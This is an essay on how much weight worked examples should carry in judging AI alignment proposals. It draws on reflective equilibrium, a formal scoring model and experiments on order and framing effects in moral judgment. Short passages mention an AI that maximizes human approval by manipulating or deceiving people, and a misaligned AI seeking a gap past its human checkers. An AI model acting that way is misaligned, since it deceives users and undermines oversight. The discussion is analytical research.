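# How Much Weight Concrete Scenarios Should Carry in Judging Abstract Alignment Proposals

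## Alignment proposals and the four uses of a concrete scenario

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what they should, though what this means is disputed. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats alignment as a relation between the thing being aligned and the properties it has to satisfy, and reads rival definitions of the field as different ways of specifying the two. An *alignment proposal* is a general account of how to make an AI system do what it should, or of what it should aim at. It is abstract because it has to cover situations that nobody has thought of yet. To judge a proposal, people usually pick a particular situation, work out what a system built on the proposal would do there, and compare the result with their own view of what is right. Sometimes the two conflict, and it is far from obvious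 what to conclude when they do.

### Methods and aims

Some alignment proposals describe how to train an AI system. Hubinger (2020) compared eleven of these in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, including AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He assessed each proposal on whether its training objective is good (outer alignment), whether the trained model actually pursues that objective (inner alignment), whether developers could afford the training, and whether the resulting system would perform well enough to compete.

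The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic used it in early work. Crowd workers rated a model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the company trained "preference models" on the resulting rankings to predict which answers people would favor. The main model then learned by trial and error to give answers that the preference models scored highly. Anthropic wrote no document defining "helpful" or "harmless" at that stage, so the workers' ratings determined what the two words meant.

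Other proposals state an aim and leave the engineering open. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI does what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought better. A more modest aim is for an AI to do what its own user would approve of after reflection. A related idea is "approval-directed agents", AIs that do only what their human supervisors would want them to do. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) traces this idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

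Several authors question the distinction between method and aim. Juggins points out that some aims are easier to implement than others, so the choice of aim cannot wait until the engineering is finished. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues similarly that working out the ideal decision often takes too much computation, so a system has to use an approximation, which becomes its target in practice. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects more broadly that some failures come from who knows what, or from whom the system serves, and count as neither technical difficulty nor moral disagreement.

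The distinction still matters here because it changes what one has to imagine. To test an aim, one supposes that the engineers have hit it and asks whether the result is good, whereas testing a method requires first working out what sort of system it would produce, which is a factual question and often the harder one. In the discussion under *The case for more alignment target analysis*, its author deliberately supposes success for an imagined developer, Dave, whose plan would really produce a misaligned AI and cause extinction. It is fair to tell Dave so, and the author argues that it is also fair to tell him that hitting his target would be worse still, even if he has no chance of hitting it, because Dave himself assumes that he might succeed. That seems right, though the comparison gives Dave no information about which outcome to expect.

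### Scenarios and case judgments

A *concrete scenario*, or worked example, is a real or imagined situation described in enough detail that we can ask what the proposal would do in it. A particular request from a person with a particular problem is usually detailed enough, but "A user faces a hard medical decision" is not. A *case judgment* is a person's or model's verdict on what is right or true in one described case.

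The definition covers both rightness and truth because alignment scenarios tend to require judgments about both. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, observes that scientists mostly use thought experiments to work out what would happen, while ethicists commonly use them to work out how to evaluate what would happen. A reader of a scenario about an AI system has to predict what the system would do and then judge whether it should, and can get either one right and the other wrong.

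Brun also distinguishes the "core" thought experiment, which is the scenario and the result a person reaches by thinking it through, from the argument that someone then builds on that result. One core can be used in several arguments, so a reader can't judge whether a scenario is good enough, or realistic enough, without knowing which argument it belongs to. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, similarly asks critics to spell out how an author is using a case before they call the use invalid.

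Both philosophers list uses for scenarios, and their lists partly overlap. Four uses matter most for alignment proposals. A scenario can clarify what a proposal means, refute a general claim by counterexample, draw out a value judgment that the proposal should respect, or forecast what will happen. Neither philosopher lists forecasting, presumably because moral philosophers seldom have to predict how a machine will behave.

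### One case put to four uses

The following case is invented. The proposal is that an AI assistant should do what the user would approve of after reflection. A user writes that her doctor has just diagnosed her with a serious illness. She asks the assistant to help her hide the diagnosis from her husband, starting with a believable excuse for the hospital appointments.

Even before anyone judges her, the case shows that "reflection" is ambiguous. She may well still want the excuse after a quiet evening with the facts she has now, but perhaps not if she knew how the next two years would go, including the afternoon when he finds the hospital letters. The proposal's wording fits both kinds of reflection, and the assistant would have to do opposite things under each. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds similar problems in the general view that what a person should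 value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. Indeterminacy and circularity are two of the problems he names, and the diagnosis case has both. The woman could become more reflective in many ways, and deciding which resulting version of her counts would require some of the values that the reflection was supposed to supply.

"Would approve of after reflection" also leaves unclear when the approval counts. Suppose the assistant could talk her into being glad of the secret. Byrnes, following the researcher Abram Demski, contrasts two designs, and the phrase could describe either. An AI built to maximize the evaluation that a human ends up giving will tend to manipulate or deceive the human. An AI that scores its plans by the human's present standards will mark down a plan to brainwash her, since she would object to it now. Even if the timing were settled, what she wants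 may change. A woman who wants secrecy in the week of a diagnosis may want something else by the summer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats a target that changes over time as a separate problem from choosing a target and from finding out what people in fact want.

For this sort of clarification, a scenario needs little more than enough detail for different readings of the proposal to give different answers. The woman need not exist, and readers need not agree about what she ought to do. Brun gives an example from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who compared a population of one million equally happy people with a population of two million. Utilitarians who count average happiness rank the two populations equal, and those who count total happiness prefer the larger. Readers can see the difference without deciding who is right. This is also the least disputed use.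 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* notes that few people would object to imagined cases as illustrations, and that the controversy is about using them to investigate reality.

Suppose a defender of the proposal claims that an assistant built this way will never help to deceive a third party, because people who reflect do not want to deceive those they love. Suppose also that the woman in the case watched her mother die of the same illness, has thought for ten years about what she would do, and would still choose silence. Her case is coherent and the proposal does not exclude it, so the defender must give up the word "never". Pointing out that such women are rare does not help, because rarity supports only the weaker claim that the assistant seldom helps with deception, which the case does not refute.

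A counterexample need only be possible, but the kind of possibility required depends on what the principle is meant to cover. Brun reports a view, associated with R. M. Hare, that principles meant to guide action in the actual world need not give the right result in fantastic ones. On this view, a case that depends on people splitting in two would be irrelevant. Someone who claims that a principle holds universally cannot dismiss such a case as easily. The hidden diagnosis could occur in an actual marriage, so it counts against the guarantee on either view.

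A bare possibility can also deserve almost as much alarm as a likelihood. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguishes situations where something is searching for a flaw from situations where nothing is. A misaligned AI looking for a way past its human checkers needs only one gap, even if most of its possible actions are harmless. An ordinary training process does not search for dangerous models, so what matters is how common they are among the models it might produce. Shlegeris admits to having confused the two situations himself. The diagnosis case could move from the second kind to the first if users discovered that "I have thought about this for years" reliably got them help with a lie, since they would then use the phrase deliberately and the case would no longer be rare.

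Neither clarification nor this refutation required a view on whether the assistant *ought* to help. Suppose a reader judges that it should not write the excuse. The proposal counts the husband's interests only so far as his wife would weigh them on reflection, and if the reader's verdict is correct, that is a defect. This argument depends on the verdict being reliable, which is a much stronger requirement than the case being possible. Many counterexamples implicitly have the same requirement. The case refutes the claim that the proposal "never leads an AI to do wrong" only if it is possible and helping the woman really would be wrong.

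Dowding uses two terms from experimental social science to describe reliability. A result has *internal validity* if we can trust it in the case itself. Suppose the woman had asked for help "keeping a medical matter private". That phrase fits her request as well as "hiding a diagnosis" does, so a verdict that changed with the wording could hardly be a response to the husband's claim to the truth. A result has *external validity* if it carries over to other cases. A verdict about a husband may be a poor guide to a case about an inquisitive employer. For Dowding, disagreement over a verdict does real damage to an argument when the verdict is its key element, and much less when the case only illustrates a point.

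The question put to the reader can also cause error. Brun records the complaint that thought experiments often force a choice between two options and so rule out the right answer. "Should the assistant help her or refuse?" does this, because the assistant could also decline to invent an excuse and offer to help her work out what to tell her husband, and when. A reader who recoiled from the excuse may have been objecting to the limited options. In that case the proposal could survive, since the third answer might be what she would approve of on reflection.

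The last use is prediction. Someone says that if a company trains an assistant toward this aim and releases it, the assistant will end up helping a great many people deceive their families. The woman is now an example of a pattern, so the claim needs a probability, which depends on how often people make such requests and how the trained system would respond. The system's response depends on the training method as well as the aim. If the company uses human ratings, the raters see a request and a reply, but the husband has no say in the rating. The system might learn to do what pleases people when they ask rather than what they would approve of after reflection. Byrnes counts a version of this among the unsolved problems of approval-directed agents: an AI cannot consult a real person about every plan, so it needs a learned substitute, whose judgments may differ from the person's. This mechanism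 is plausible, but without frequencies it supports only a weak forecast, however easy the scene is to picture.

It is often unclear whether a writer is forecasting. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) begins by granting that AI may quite possibly bring a golden age, then turns to the pessimistic case. That concession doesn't weaken the essay as an account of how things could go wrong, but a forecast would have to weigh the probability of the bad outcome against that of the good one. Arguments about scenarios go wrong when people confuse forecasts with counterexamples. "Nobody would ever ask for that" is a fair objection to a forecast, but it doesn't answer a counterexample, which only has to be possible. For the same reason, showing that a scenario could happen is enough to establish a counterexample but adds very little to a forecast.

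### Which should give way

Suppose the reader has thought about the wording, considered the third option, and still holds that the assistant must not help to deceive the husband. The defender still holds that an assistant should do what its user would approve of after reflection, and the woman would approve. The defender could add "so long as this wrongs nobody else" to the proposal, but would then have to say what wrongs a person. The defender could also limit the proposal to matters that concern the user alone, though it is hard to say whether an illness within a marriage is one of them. Or the reader could drop the verdict, reasoning that the diagnosis is the woman's to disclose and that unease about secrets between spouses is a poor guide to what an assistant should do.

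According to Brun, a refuting thought experiment can show that something needs revision but cannot settle by itself what to revise. He is working with the idea of reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting principles and case judgments to each other until they fit. For Dowding, whether one case can refute a moral theory depends on what moral theories are like. One decisive case could refute a theory if moral theories resemble mathematical theorems, but if they resemble scientific theories, a single case can give strong reasons for doubt without being decisive.

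When a proposal conflicts with a verdict on a case, we have to decide which should give way and by how much, since the choice is rarely all or nothing. A developer who learns of the hidden diagnosis might keep the proposal, trust it somewhat less, and hold off using it where a third person could be deceived.

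## How philosophers weigh case judgments against principles

### Rules and inferences

The idea that either a principle or a case judgment may be revised comes from logic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that rules of deductive inference and particular inferences justify each other. Encyclopedia.com's *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes him: "A rule is amended if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept". We also throw out an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman granted that this justification is circular but called the circle virtuous.

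Many people accept the following argument at first: all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The same pattern leads from "all dogs are animals" and "some animals are cats" to "some dogs are cats". Nobody will accept that conclusion, so we have to reject the pattern and, with it, the argument about roses, however natural it felt.

### Which judgments count

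John Rawls brought this way of thinking into ethics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he called its end state reflective equilibrium, but he had already published a stricter procedure in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He began that paper by describing competent judges. They have at least normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, keep an open mind, try to correct for their own biases, and can imagine each party's interests as if they were their own. He refused to define competence by the principles a judge accepts, since he wanted to use the judges to test principles.

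Even a competent judge's verdict had to meet seven conditions before it counted as a considered judgment:

- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- The judge does not stand to gain.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
- The judge feels certain.
- Other competent judges, at other times and places, decide similar cases the same way.
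- The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

The last condition prevents vicious circularity, because a verdict derived from a principle can't test that principle. The third makes alignment proposals harder to test, because it excludes every hypothetical case. Rawls wanted problems that people knew from ordinary life and had had time to think about. The case of the woman hiding her diagnosis would fail because it is invented, though a judge could find a real marriage like hers. A scenario about an AI system running a government has no real counterpart.

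By 1971 Rawls had relaxed his filter on which judgments count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists the later conditions as the ability, opportunity and desire to reach the right decision, and it includes thought experiments among the arguments a person should consider. Rawls still discarded judgments that people make with hesitation. Knight rejects that rule because hesitant judgments may capture something we come to think important. The encyclopedia's example is someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull toward equality. The rule would discard the one judgment that might have led him to better views. Knight seems to be right, at least about AI, because people have little experience of the situations in question, and a filter for confidence would mostly select people who don't realize this.

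### When a principle overrules a verdict

Rawls then looked for principles that would reproduce these judgments, so that someone who applied the principles deliberately would reach the same verdict in each case. He set three more tests. Competent judges should come to accept the principles after open discussion, the principles should settle cases that had puzzled everyone, and a principle should remain convincing when judgments conflict with it.

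In Rawls's example, competent people often condemn a man for traits of character he could not have changed even if he had chosen to. When someone points out the rule against condemning people for such traits, many decide the rule is right and withdraw the blame. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to explain what caused the mistaken verdict, perhaps a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias.

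Rawls thought that the considered judgments of competent people are our best evidence of the human sense of right and wrong, but that some of them are mistaken. He thought comparing them with a principle that fits most of them was a good way to find the mistakes, so he allowed either the judgments or the principle to be revised. Even the convictions he held most firmly, such as those against religious intolerance, were only "provisional fixed points".

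A reader of the diagnosis case who adjusts the proposal and her own verdicts until they fit, and stops there, has reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares the result to a grammar, which describes what a speaker already knows how to do. A similar description of someone's moral sense will include its faults as well as its virtues.

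To reach a *wide* equilibrium, the reader has to consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and background theories about people and society. She might ask what a human secretary owes to an employer's husband, or find out how often people regret such secrets. Norman Daniels, who worked out the wide version in detail, added that a background theory helps only if it has some support apart from the verdicts it is supposed to back up. If the reader believes that spouses have a claim to medical truth only because the excuse made her recoil, citing that belief adds no support for the recoil. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish the wide search, since it includes every plausible principle and every argument about it. In practice, people compare a few familiar views.

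### A formal model

None of this determines how many conflicting case judgments a good principle can survive. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, apply wide reflective equilibrium to software design and note that it offers no near-algorithmic procedure for making moral decisions. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supplied such a procedure for narrow reflective equilibrium.

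Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and the logical relations among them. An imaginary agent has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, measure how well she is doing.

*Account* measures the match between her commitments and what the theory implies. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to a total $D$, and each implication on which she has taken no view adds 0.3. If the topic has $N$ sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one, then

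$$A = 1 - (D/N)^2.$$

*Systematicity* rewards a theory that gets a lot out of a few principles. With $p$ principles that together imply $q$ sentences, themselves included,

$$S = 1 - \left(\frac{p-1}{q}\right)^2.$$

*Faithfulness* measures how much of her starting point she has kept. If she has dropped or reversed $L$ of her initial commitments,

$$F = 1 - (L/N)^2.$$

She may add new commitments at no cost. The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

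$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F.$$

The agent picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. The process always stops, because no step can lower the score and there are only finitely many possible states.

One of their examples has five initial judgments, here labeled *a* to *e*. Principle P implies *a*, *b* and *c*, contradicts *d*, and leaves *e* open. Principle Q implies *c*, *d* and *e*, contradicts *b*, and leaves *a* open. P and Q contradict each other. The published run used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The agent first adopts Q, with *a* as a second principle, and reverses *b* to match. She then removes *a* from the theory, because at these weights the gain in simplicity outweighs leaving one judgment unexplained. Finally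 she gives up *a* as a judgment too, which leaves her with Q alone and three of her five initial judgments.

P alone would have scored exactly as well, and the program chose between them at random. This is a small example of the indeterminacy that critics have long complained about in the method. Rawls had allowed that one person might be able to reach several equilibria.

The weights determine how much a judgment about a case counts against a neat theory. The first row below is the published result, and the other two follow from the same formulas.

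| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Best theory | Initial judgments lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | P alone, or Q alone | two of five |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | P with *e* added, or Q with *a* added | one of five |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | the five judgments themselves, as five principles | none |

Critics including the philosopher Richard Brandt have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and its defenders have replied that it resolves inconsistencies. Beisbart and colleagues point out that both claims depend on the weights, which hardly anyone had specified. Their own results aren't limited to one set of weights, though. When they drew the weights at random for 500 runs, 88 percent ended at the best available score.

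Because the formulas use squares, each additional judgment that a theory gets wrong lowers its account score by more than the last. With seven sentences in the topic, as here, the first error lowers the score by 1/49 and the second by a further 3/49, so a single adverse case barely affects an otherwise well-fitting theory. The modelers chose this deliberately, and someone who thinks one clear atrocity should be enough to reject a proposal would choose a different function. The model also treats all commitments as equally important. Real people don't, but the modelers say that weights for single commitments would be easy to add.

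### Cases without principles

In the table's last row, the theory has been reduced to a list of verdicts. Most theorists see this as a failure, but Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, would not be troubled by the lack of a general principle.

Dancy argues that a feature which counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you. But if I learn that you stole it from the library, he thinks that reason disappears, rather than being outweighed by the library's claim. If he is right, any principle that lists the features that make acts right will be wrong in some cases, and a person finds the right answer by looking closely at the case. That person can still misjudge the case, but corrects the mistake by looking more carefully at the details, never by consulting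 the principle.

In the diagnosis case, a particularist could hold that the woman's reflective approval is an excellent reason to help her choose a treatment but no reason to help her deceive her husband. On this view, the scenario carries great weight in judging the proposal, but some difference in another marriage may reverse the verdict. Anyone who uses particularism to strengthen a counterexample should accept both consequences.

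Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, which would be impossible if the cases had no pattern in common. Dancy can answer that people may follow a pattern that nobody can write down as a principle. Brad Hooker makes the more practical objection that we could not rely on a particularist, because we could not tell in advance what he would do. This seems the more serious worry for an AI system, since most of the cases come up only after its developers have had to decide whether to release it.

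Reflective equilibrium may be compatible with Dancy's particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the index to one of Rawls's later books defines the method as bringing judgments "at all levels of generality" into agreement, without mentioning principles. A particularist could accept this definition and expect most of the judgments that remain to be about particular cases.

### Coherent and unreasonable

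Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine someone who judges that we are morally required to kill people at random. He could be calm, well informed, confident and without a personal stake. On the standard account, his judgment enters the process like any other, and he may bring the rest of his views into line with it. He also gets a perfect score on the formal model if "kill at random" is his only principle, he accepts everything it implies, and he gives up none of his initial views.

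One remedy is to admit only judgments that already have some justification. Most defenders of the method reject this because, they argue, what counts as justification is itself in dispute and should be settled by considering all the theories. Knight doubts even that people must have evidence for the judgments they put in. T. M. Scanlon instead denies that reaching equilibrium guarantees justification. We can grant that someone has searched conscientiously, review his starting point and revisions, and still think his conclusions unjustified. The encyclopedia compares him to a scientist immovably committed to creationism, whose bad results are little evidence against scientific procedure.

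Accepting these replies means conceding Kelly and McGrath's point that reaching equilibrium is not enough for justification, since a person can complete the process and remain unjustified. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, agree that the target has to be more than a coherent position. One common addition is to give a person's initial commitments some independent weight, so that nobody can reach coherence just by discarding the inconvenient ones. That doesn't help here, because random killing is the man's initial commitment.

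The 1951 filter does better. A man who imagined each victim's interests as his own would have trouble reaching this verdict, and other competent judges would not share it, so it would fail the test of stability. The drawbacks are that somebody has to decide who is competent, and that requiring sympathy builds in some moral content. The filter still seems worth using, because a development team that checked a proposal only against its own members' verdicts could get a perfect fit and learn very little.

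### The charge of prejudice

Brandt objected mainly to starting from moral beliefs that people hold with confidence. A person's confidence in a belief is a fact about that person, and he could find no reason to treat it as a measure of how credible the belief is. If the initial beliefs have no credibility, making them coherent does not give them any.

Peter Singer gives an evolutionary argument against relying on some case judgments. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it will kill one, but most would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although that would also kill one to save five. Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned people's brains and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered up-close cases like the footbridge. Singer attributes this to our evolutionary history, since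 our ancestors faced hand-to-hand violence for a very long time, while killing by throwing a switch has been possible for only a century or two. How long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so he concludes that we should not build a moral theory around judgments that depend on it.

Defenders of wide equilibrium can accept nearly all of this. They can treat Singer's explanation as a background theory, and a person who finds it convincing should revise her verdict on the footbridge or set it aside. Singer thought the method was "close to vacuous" because it could absorb every criticism in this way. Scanlon replied that the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds, since the method still rules out declaring any class of judgments justified, or excluding any class, in advance.

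Scanlon has the stronger argument, because Singer's own argument relies on a moral judgment. Psychology might explain why people treat the footbridge and the switch differently, but it can't establish that the difference is morally irrelevant. Singer and most readers find that obvious, which makes it a considered judgment of a fairly general kind. He is trusting one judgment over another and giving a reason, as Rawls did with blame. His argument therefore works against individual verdicts when someone can show that an irrelevant feature produced them, but it doesn't justify a developer in dismissing an unwelcome case as "just intuition".

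O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, offers another defense of Rawls, pointing out that Rawls relied on judgments shared by competent judges rather than on any one person's intuitions. Rawls expected individual predilections to cancel out over many judges and many cases, but this only works for errors that differ from judge to judge. If evolution has given everyone the same bias, the judges will agree but may all be wrong.

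### How far a verdict should move the odds

A small calculation makes the difference visible. It is an illustration with invented error rates. Suppose a judge considers what a proposal would do in one case and says that it would do wrong. Suppose also that the judge errs with probability $e$, whether the proposal is in fact right or wrong about the case. The chance of an adverse verdict is then $1-e$ if the proposal is wrong and $e$ if it is right. By Bayes' rule, the verdict multiplies the odds that the proposal is wrong about the case by

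$$\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

For a judge who errs one time in ten, the factor is 9, and for one who errs three times in ten, it is about 2.3. At $e = 0.5$ the factor is 1, so the verdict provides no evidence. Brandt's doubt amounts to the claim that nobody has shown $e$ to be below 0.5.

Suppose five judges, each with an error rate of $e = 0.3$, all condemn what the proposal would do in the same case. If their errors are independent, the factors multiply to $(0.7/0.3)^5$, or about 69. If a shared upbringing or the same slanted description makes all five right or wrong together, their verdicts carry only as much information as one, and the factor stays at 2.3. The table starts from a 20 percent chance that the proposal is wrong about the case.

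| Adverse verdicts | Factor | Chance that the proposal is wrong about the case |
|---|---|---|
| One, e = 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| One, e = 0.3 | 2.3 | 37% |
| Five independent, e = 0.3 | 69 | 95% |
| Five with one shared source of error, e = 0.3 | 2.3 | 37% |
| Five, with a 10% chance that they share one source, e = 0.3 | 6.9 | 63% |

In the last row, a one-in-ten chance that the judges share their source of error cuts the factor from 69 to about 7. Independent judges would be unanimous if the proposal were wrong, but judges with a shared bias would also be unanimous if it were right, and the second possibility soon dominates. Past a certain point, finding a judge who would make different mistakes is more useful than recruiting another of the same kind. In the diagnosis case, that might mean asking people who have kept such a secret and people who have had one kept from them.

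These probabilities concern one case. The claim that the proposal never leads an AI to do wrong is at least as likely to be false as the proposal is to go wrong in that case, but the probabilities are much weaker evidence about whether the proposal usually does well. The error rate also has to be estimated, and psychologists have shown that verdicts can change with the order and wording of the cases, even among professional philosophers.

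## Experiments on order and wording

An *order effect* is a change in a judgment caused by which case a person saw first. A *framing effect* is a change caused by rewording a case without altering its facts. Neither order nor wording can make an act right or wrong, so a verdict that depends on either is poor evidence about an alignment proposal.

Until the early 2010s, experimenters had looked for these effects almost entirely in people without philosophical training, according to Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Philosophers could therefore reply that the results did not apply to them. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, describes how they often make this reply, known as the *expertise defence*. They argue that ordinary people's mistakes about moral cases should not count against professional philosophers' judgments,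 just as untrained people's mistakes about physics do not count against physicists' judgments. The analogy assumes that philosophical training makes a person's verdicts on cases more reliable, which experiments can test.

### The order of the cases

The most thorough check is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They emailed academics at American universities and got answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Most had doctorates, and 104 of the philosophers were professors who specialized in ethics.

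The experiment used three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In Push, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker off a footbridge into its path. Drop is like Push, except that a lever opens a trapdoor under the hiker, so nobody touches him. Each respondent saw Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, and rated what the person did from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

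The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the same act went from mildly good to slightly bad. The rating for Push hardly changed, from 5.5 in first place to 5.2 in second, and Drop went from 4.8 to 4.3. Schwitzgebel (2012) explains in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* the lopsided pattern he and Cushman had found in an earlier experiment. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to condemn flipping the switch too, but people who have just approved of flipping the switch don't go on to approve of pushing. The order therefore also affects how many people think the two acts are morally alike.

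| Gave both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All respondents, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers as a whole showed order effects about as large as other academics did. The ethics professors seem to have had larger effects than their colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into it because they compared so many subgroups. They found no group of philosophers with smaller order effects than the rest. That includes the 77 percent who already knew the trolley problem and the main principle philosophers use to explain it, the 40 percent who said they had held a stable opinion about both before the experiment,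 and the 20 percent who called themselves experts on them.

Changing a verdict after seeing another case can be reasonable. Someone who sees Push first may notice that flipping the switch also kills a person who was in no danger, and may judge Switch more severely as a result. This explanation is plausible for students new to the problem but much less so for philosophers who have taught both cases for years, so the same results are more troubling in philosophers.

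The experimenters asked half the respondents to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, against 49 for everyone else. Reflection made them less likely to rate the two cases alike (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent without the instructions). But the effect of question order was no smaller, even though these respondents met Rawls's later conditions for considered judgments reasonably well.

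### The wording of the cases

The same respondents then read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them for certain. Program B had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read the same choice with the outcomes stated as deaths, so under Program A, 600 people would die. A second story, about a nuclear meltdown, worked the same way, and the experimenters pooled the two. The design comes from a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

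Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky program when the first story they read described how many people would die, and 32 percent when it described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent. Enforced reflection again made no detectable difference, nor did familiarity with framing effects.

The two wordings may not mean quite the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make the sure option better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced choices on the second story as much as on the first. Instead, when people read one story in one wording and the next in the other, their choices moved closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman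 also point out that experts on framing would presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. This is a decent reply, though they grant that another rational explanation might exist.

A more important reservation is that both programs save 200 people on average, so many moral views have no preference between them, and a person who has to pick one has little to go on except how the options sound. The 47-point gap among philosophers shows that wording can settle a near tie. We shouldn't expect a gap that large when one option is plainly terrible.

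Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one scenario, a shark is heading for five swimmers. A man on the pier could draw it away by making loud noises, but it would then kill a fisherman. Participants judged whether he should make the noises, which would result in "the five swimmers being saved" in one version and "the fisherman being killed" in the other. The difference in wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. A version of the disease problem affected both groups, and was the only one of the five scenarios to have a clearly significant effect on the philosophers.

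Across all five scenarios, the framing effect was slightly smaller for philosophers than for laypeople, but the difference was not significant. The philosophers' advantage on the shark case is also uncertain, since Wiegmann acknowledged in a discussion of the results that the laypeople's effect there would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. This leaves a limited version of the expertise defence, in which philosophers may resist particular biases in particular kinds of case. Finding out which requires experiments, because a philosopher's confidence that she is immune doesn't settle the question. An AI developer who hires ethicists to judge scenarios gets people who know the arguments, but has no good reason to expect their verdicts to be steadier than laypeople's.

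### Whether the principles change too

The *doctrine of double effect* holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the hiker's body stops the boxcar, so his death is part of how the five survive. In Switch, the five would still survive if the sidetrack were empty. The doctrine therefore gives a reason to judge the two acts differently, and people who see no moral difference between them have a reason to reject it.

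Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) had people judge the cases and then asked whether they endorsed the doctrine. Among philosophers, 62 percent of those who saw Switch before Push endorsed it, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. The questionnaire also included a pair of cases about moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one happens to cause harm. Schwitzgebel reports that 70 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encourages people to rate the paired cases differently, compared with 28 percent when both came in the opposite order. Among people with doctorates and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. He concludes that some philosophers' skill is largely in finding principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons.

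If that is right, it is a problem for reflective equilibrium. Suppose the order of a questionnaire leads someone to a verdict, and she then adopts a principle because of that verdict. The principle can neither correct the verdict nor give it independent support. Because the two would fit together, she would have no sign that anything had gone wrong.

But the result did not replicate. In the 2015 experiment, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points in the opposite direction to 6 points in the original direction, which excludes the 16-point gap found in 2012.

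Unlike the original experiment, the 2015 one put the disease and meltdown stories between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, gave half the philosophers instructions to reflect, and showed about half of them Drop instead of Push. Only 66 philosophers took the questionnaire under conditions close to the original ones and had not already heard of this line of research. Among them, 55 percent endorsed the doctrine in one order and 54 percent in the other, but with so few people a real 16-point gap could easily go unnoticed. The later questionnaire also had no moral luck cases, so it could not be used to check the larger swing from 70 to 28 percent.

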